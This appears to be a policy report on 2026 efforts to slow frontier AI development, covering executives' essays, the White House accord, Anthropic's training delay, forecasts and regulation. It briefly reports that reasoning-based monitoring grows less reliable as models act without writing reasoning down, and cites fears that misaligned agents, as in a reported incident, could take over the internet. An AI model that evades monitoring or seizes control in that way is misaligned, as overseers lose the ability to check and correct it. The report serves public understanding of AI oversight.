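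In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures from Meta and Google DeepMind.

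### Calls for restraint in September

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its model Astra, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

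Pachocki also explained why OpenAI was not stopping. It was concentrating on automating AI research because he believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier", though he did not claim that greatly accelerating the research was the right choice for researchers as a group. This is unusually direct evidence for the second step of the argument, in which rivals copy each other or lose ground. He added that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI, which is a reason for speed unrelated to market share. He called this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but not an excuse for recklessness.

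On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between his employer and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

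Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause the same day. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress without a halt. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He argued that with today's models, an extra year or two of alignment research could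 greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
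- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

In his plan, Amodei accepts much of the claim that nobody can slow down alone. The evaluators are the only part one company can introduce by itself, and they don't directly slow anything down. Competition law also restricts agreements between companies. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that developers could coordinate.

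### How rivals and governments replied

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that shifting towards safety would require some sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American developers. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI would also delay selling shares to the public. Altman later said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The delay may have spared OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but the company still needed investors' money.

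Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied that Amodei was "right". President Trump disagreed, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Chinese officials understandably heard a call to compete with China as well as a call for caution.

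On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks they accepted:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release.
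- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company can train more capable models. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". If all six companies keep to it, paying for auditors puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. But a company that quietly skips a layer faces no legal penalty, so the companies have to trust each other. Amodei called the agreement "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

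OpenAI held its annual developer event on the same day and presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. The slowdown that Amodei and Altman discussed concerned how quickly developers train new models. It would not stop customers from giving existing models more access to their accounts and systems, which is where the five-step argument starts. Under the accord, Birch, the wholesaler, could still connect its payment agent to the warehouse forklifts.

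### Anthropic's delay and the "race to the top"

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI and announced that the company had already taken some steps by itself:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.
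- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. In its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic had promised to delay only under certain conditions, most of which depend on its competitors. Anthropic did not publicly claim that those conditions applied, so the delay went beyond what it had firmly promised.

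Amodei expects such steps to influence competitors through what he calls a race to the top. Rivals can copy a careful company's published safety methods, and may need to match its practices to attract staff. The public can also judge all the companies better once one of them publishes a detailed analysis of the risks. Amodei says that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

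Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

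Amodei admits that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals' standards but also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz thinks that influence does not justify speeding up the race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He points out that Amodei says the strategy still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead.

The events of 2026 partly support Amodei's theory. Altman matched the promise on evaluators almost immediately, and six companies then accepted outside auditing in principle. OpenAI also responded to the November essay within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed two safety principles for the whole industry, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested an industry-wide measure of AI capability based on perplexity, which is roughly how well a model predicts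 text. Any rule that limits the rate of progress would need a measure of this kind.

Principles and auditors are easier for other developers to copy than a delay, though. In the first days of December, there was no public sign that another major developer had postponed a training run to match Anthropic's delay. But a few days was too little time to expect that, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer.

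Neither company has suffered an obvious loss from slowing down. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some start-ups that buy AI from the two developers. A start-up that has built its product on Claude may depend on the next version being better. If customers moved to a developer that had made no such pledge, that would be good evidence for the second step of the argument, but worry alone is not.

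### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results as medians:

| Measure | What it holds back | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The start of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
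| A 14-day wait for every new model | The use of new models in capabilities research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | The use of new models in capabilities research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later |

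The six-week delay has such a small effect because it happens only once and research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers and their existing models can keep improving the training methods and testing them on a small scale. The big run then starts with better methods, which makes up for most of the lost time.

A waiting period slows the research itself each time a new model is finished. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days and normally uses it immediately to help build the next. With a 75-day wait, its researchers would spend 75 of every 90 days working with the previous model. In the table, full automation of AI research comes later by roughly the length of one wait, and the later milestone by nearly twice that. The delay probably grows because AI does more of the research over time, so working without the best model slows progress more.

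These estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed the rule would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. The company may also drop the experiment, but the estimate is based on it continuing throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

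Amodei describes the same six weeks as "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase almost half its lead. It is hard to fully accept both this and the estimate of 2–3 days. If Anthropic's research hardly slows down, its position in the race hardly suffers, and the delay is weak evidence about whether a company can exercise real restraint without falling behind. The company could still lose sales if its next product reaches customers six weeks late.

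The delay was meant to do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal, the public benefits even if those capabilities arrive no later than they would have otherwise. But Amodei had argued in September for gaining a year or two, and by these estimates even the 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require would gain about two months before AI research is fully automated.

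### Whether China would wait

Bessent's objection is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone. It is weaker against a short delay, because a country that is ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead. If the American lead were six months, a two-month delay would use up a third of it, while a one-year delay would put China in front.

Anthropic largely shares Bessent's premise. In its scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they now mostly need to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He reaches a different conclusion from Bessent because he thinks the United States can protect its lead in other ways, especially by restricting exports of AI technology.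 According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks that reducing the risk from AI to a very low level will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

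Nobody has tested whether China would respond to such an offer. Guo condemned confrontation, but he didn't say in his remark what China would do if the United States slowed down first. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country learn about an accident before assuming the worst, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

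The security consultant John Strand told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. When an American official announces that China will not pause, he makes it harder for anyone in Washington to test whether it would, and gives Chinese officials a reason to expect that the United States will not pause either.

### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting AI companies set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

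Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to, under threat of heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. If they earned as much as the company's engineers, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply to work at the company. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

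Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this. He wants a law that requires embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and he wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Under such a law, Anthropic could not remove the evaluators if they became inconvenient. But Karpf also distrusts rules that the industry has designed for itself, and would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission use their existing powers more aggressively.

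A more cynical commenter, quoted by InfoQ, accused both companies of using public fear to become protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. There is no evidence of such a plan, though a giant company could afford expensive audits more easily than a start-up could. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, gave a more practical reason for suspicion. He wrote that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Outsiders can check this by comparing the bills the companies support with those they try to stop.

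Lifland supports the evaluators, the mandatory testing and the waiting period, but disagrees with Amodei about what else the law should limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain danger thresholds unless their safeguards have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Researchers are still poor at assessing risk, so officials applying Amodei's rule would have to make disputed judgements about each model. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would also hold back research that turned out to be harmless.

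A developer that delays voluntarily can lose ground to competitors that don't. Either rule would prevent this among American developers by making them all wait, just as an exchange-wide trading pause stops all traders at once. They could still lose ground to developers abroad.

### Regulation as a competitive disadvantage

Governments also compete, and some have treated safety rules as a burden on their own companies. The main duties that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk systems, including effective human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

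The Commission said the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, which would be a sensible reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals. But it also presented the change as part of a programme to cut paperwork and make European firms more competitive, so rivalry was at least part of the case for it. The postponement mostly affects firms that use AI to make decisions about people, and gives them at least 16 more months in which the Act does not require human oversight. It doesn't cover the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

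The US federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan proposed considering a state's AI rules when distributing federal money, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that American companies could not win the AI race while complying with fifty different sets of rules.

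A later White House framework would have Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, and Lotz described the question as still under debate in Washington at the end of November. Companies face a difficulty if fifty states define the same risk differently, and a single strict federal law would solve it. The framework's critics object to removing state rules before a comparably strong federal law exists.

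The administration has not opposed every form of oversight. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after calling off a signing ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every regulation. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier AI. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development. Until Congress acts, developers must comply with state laws such as California's, unless a court strikes them down.
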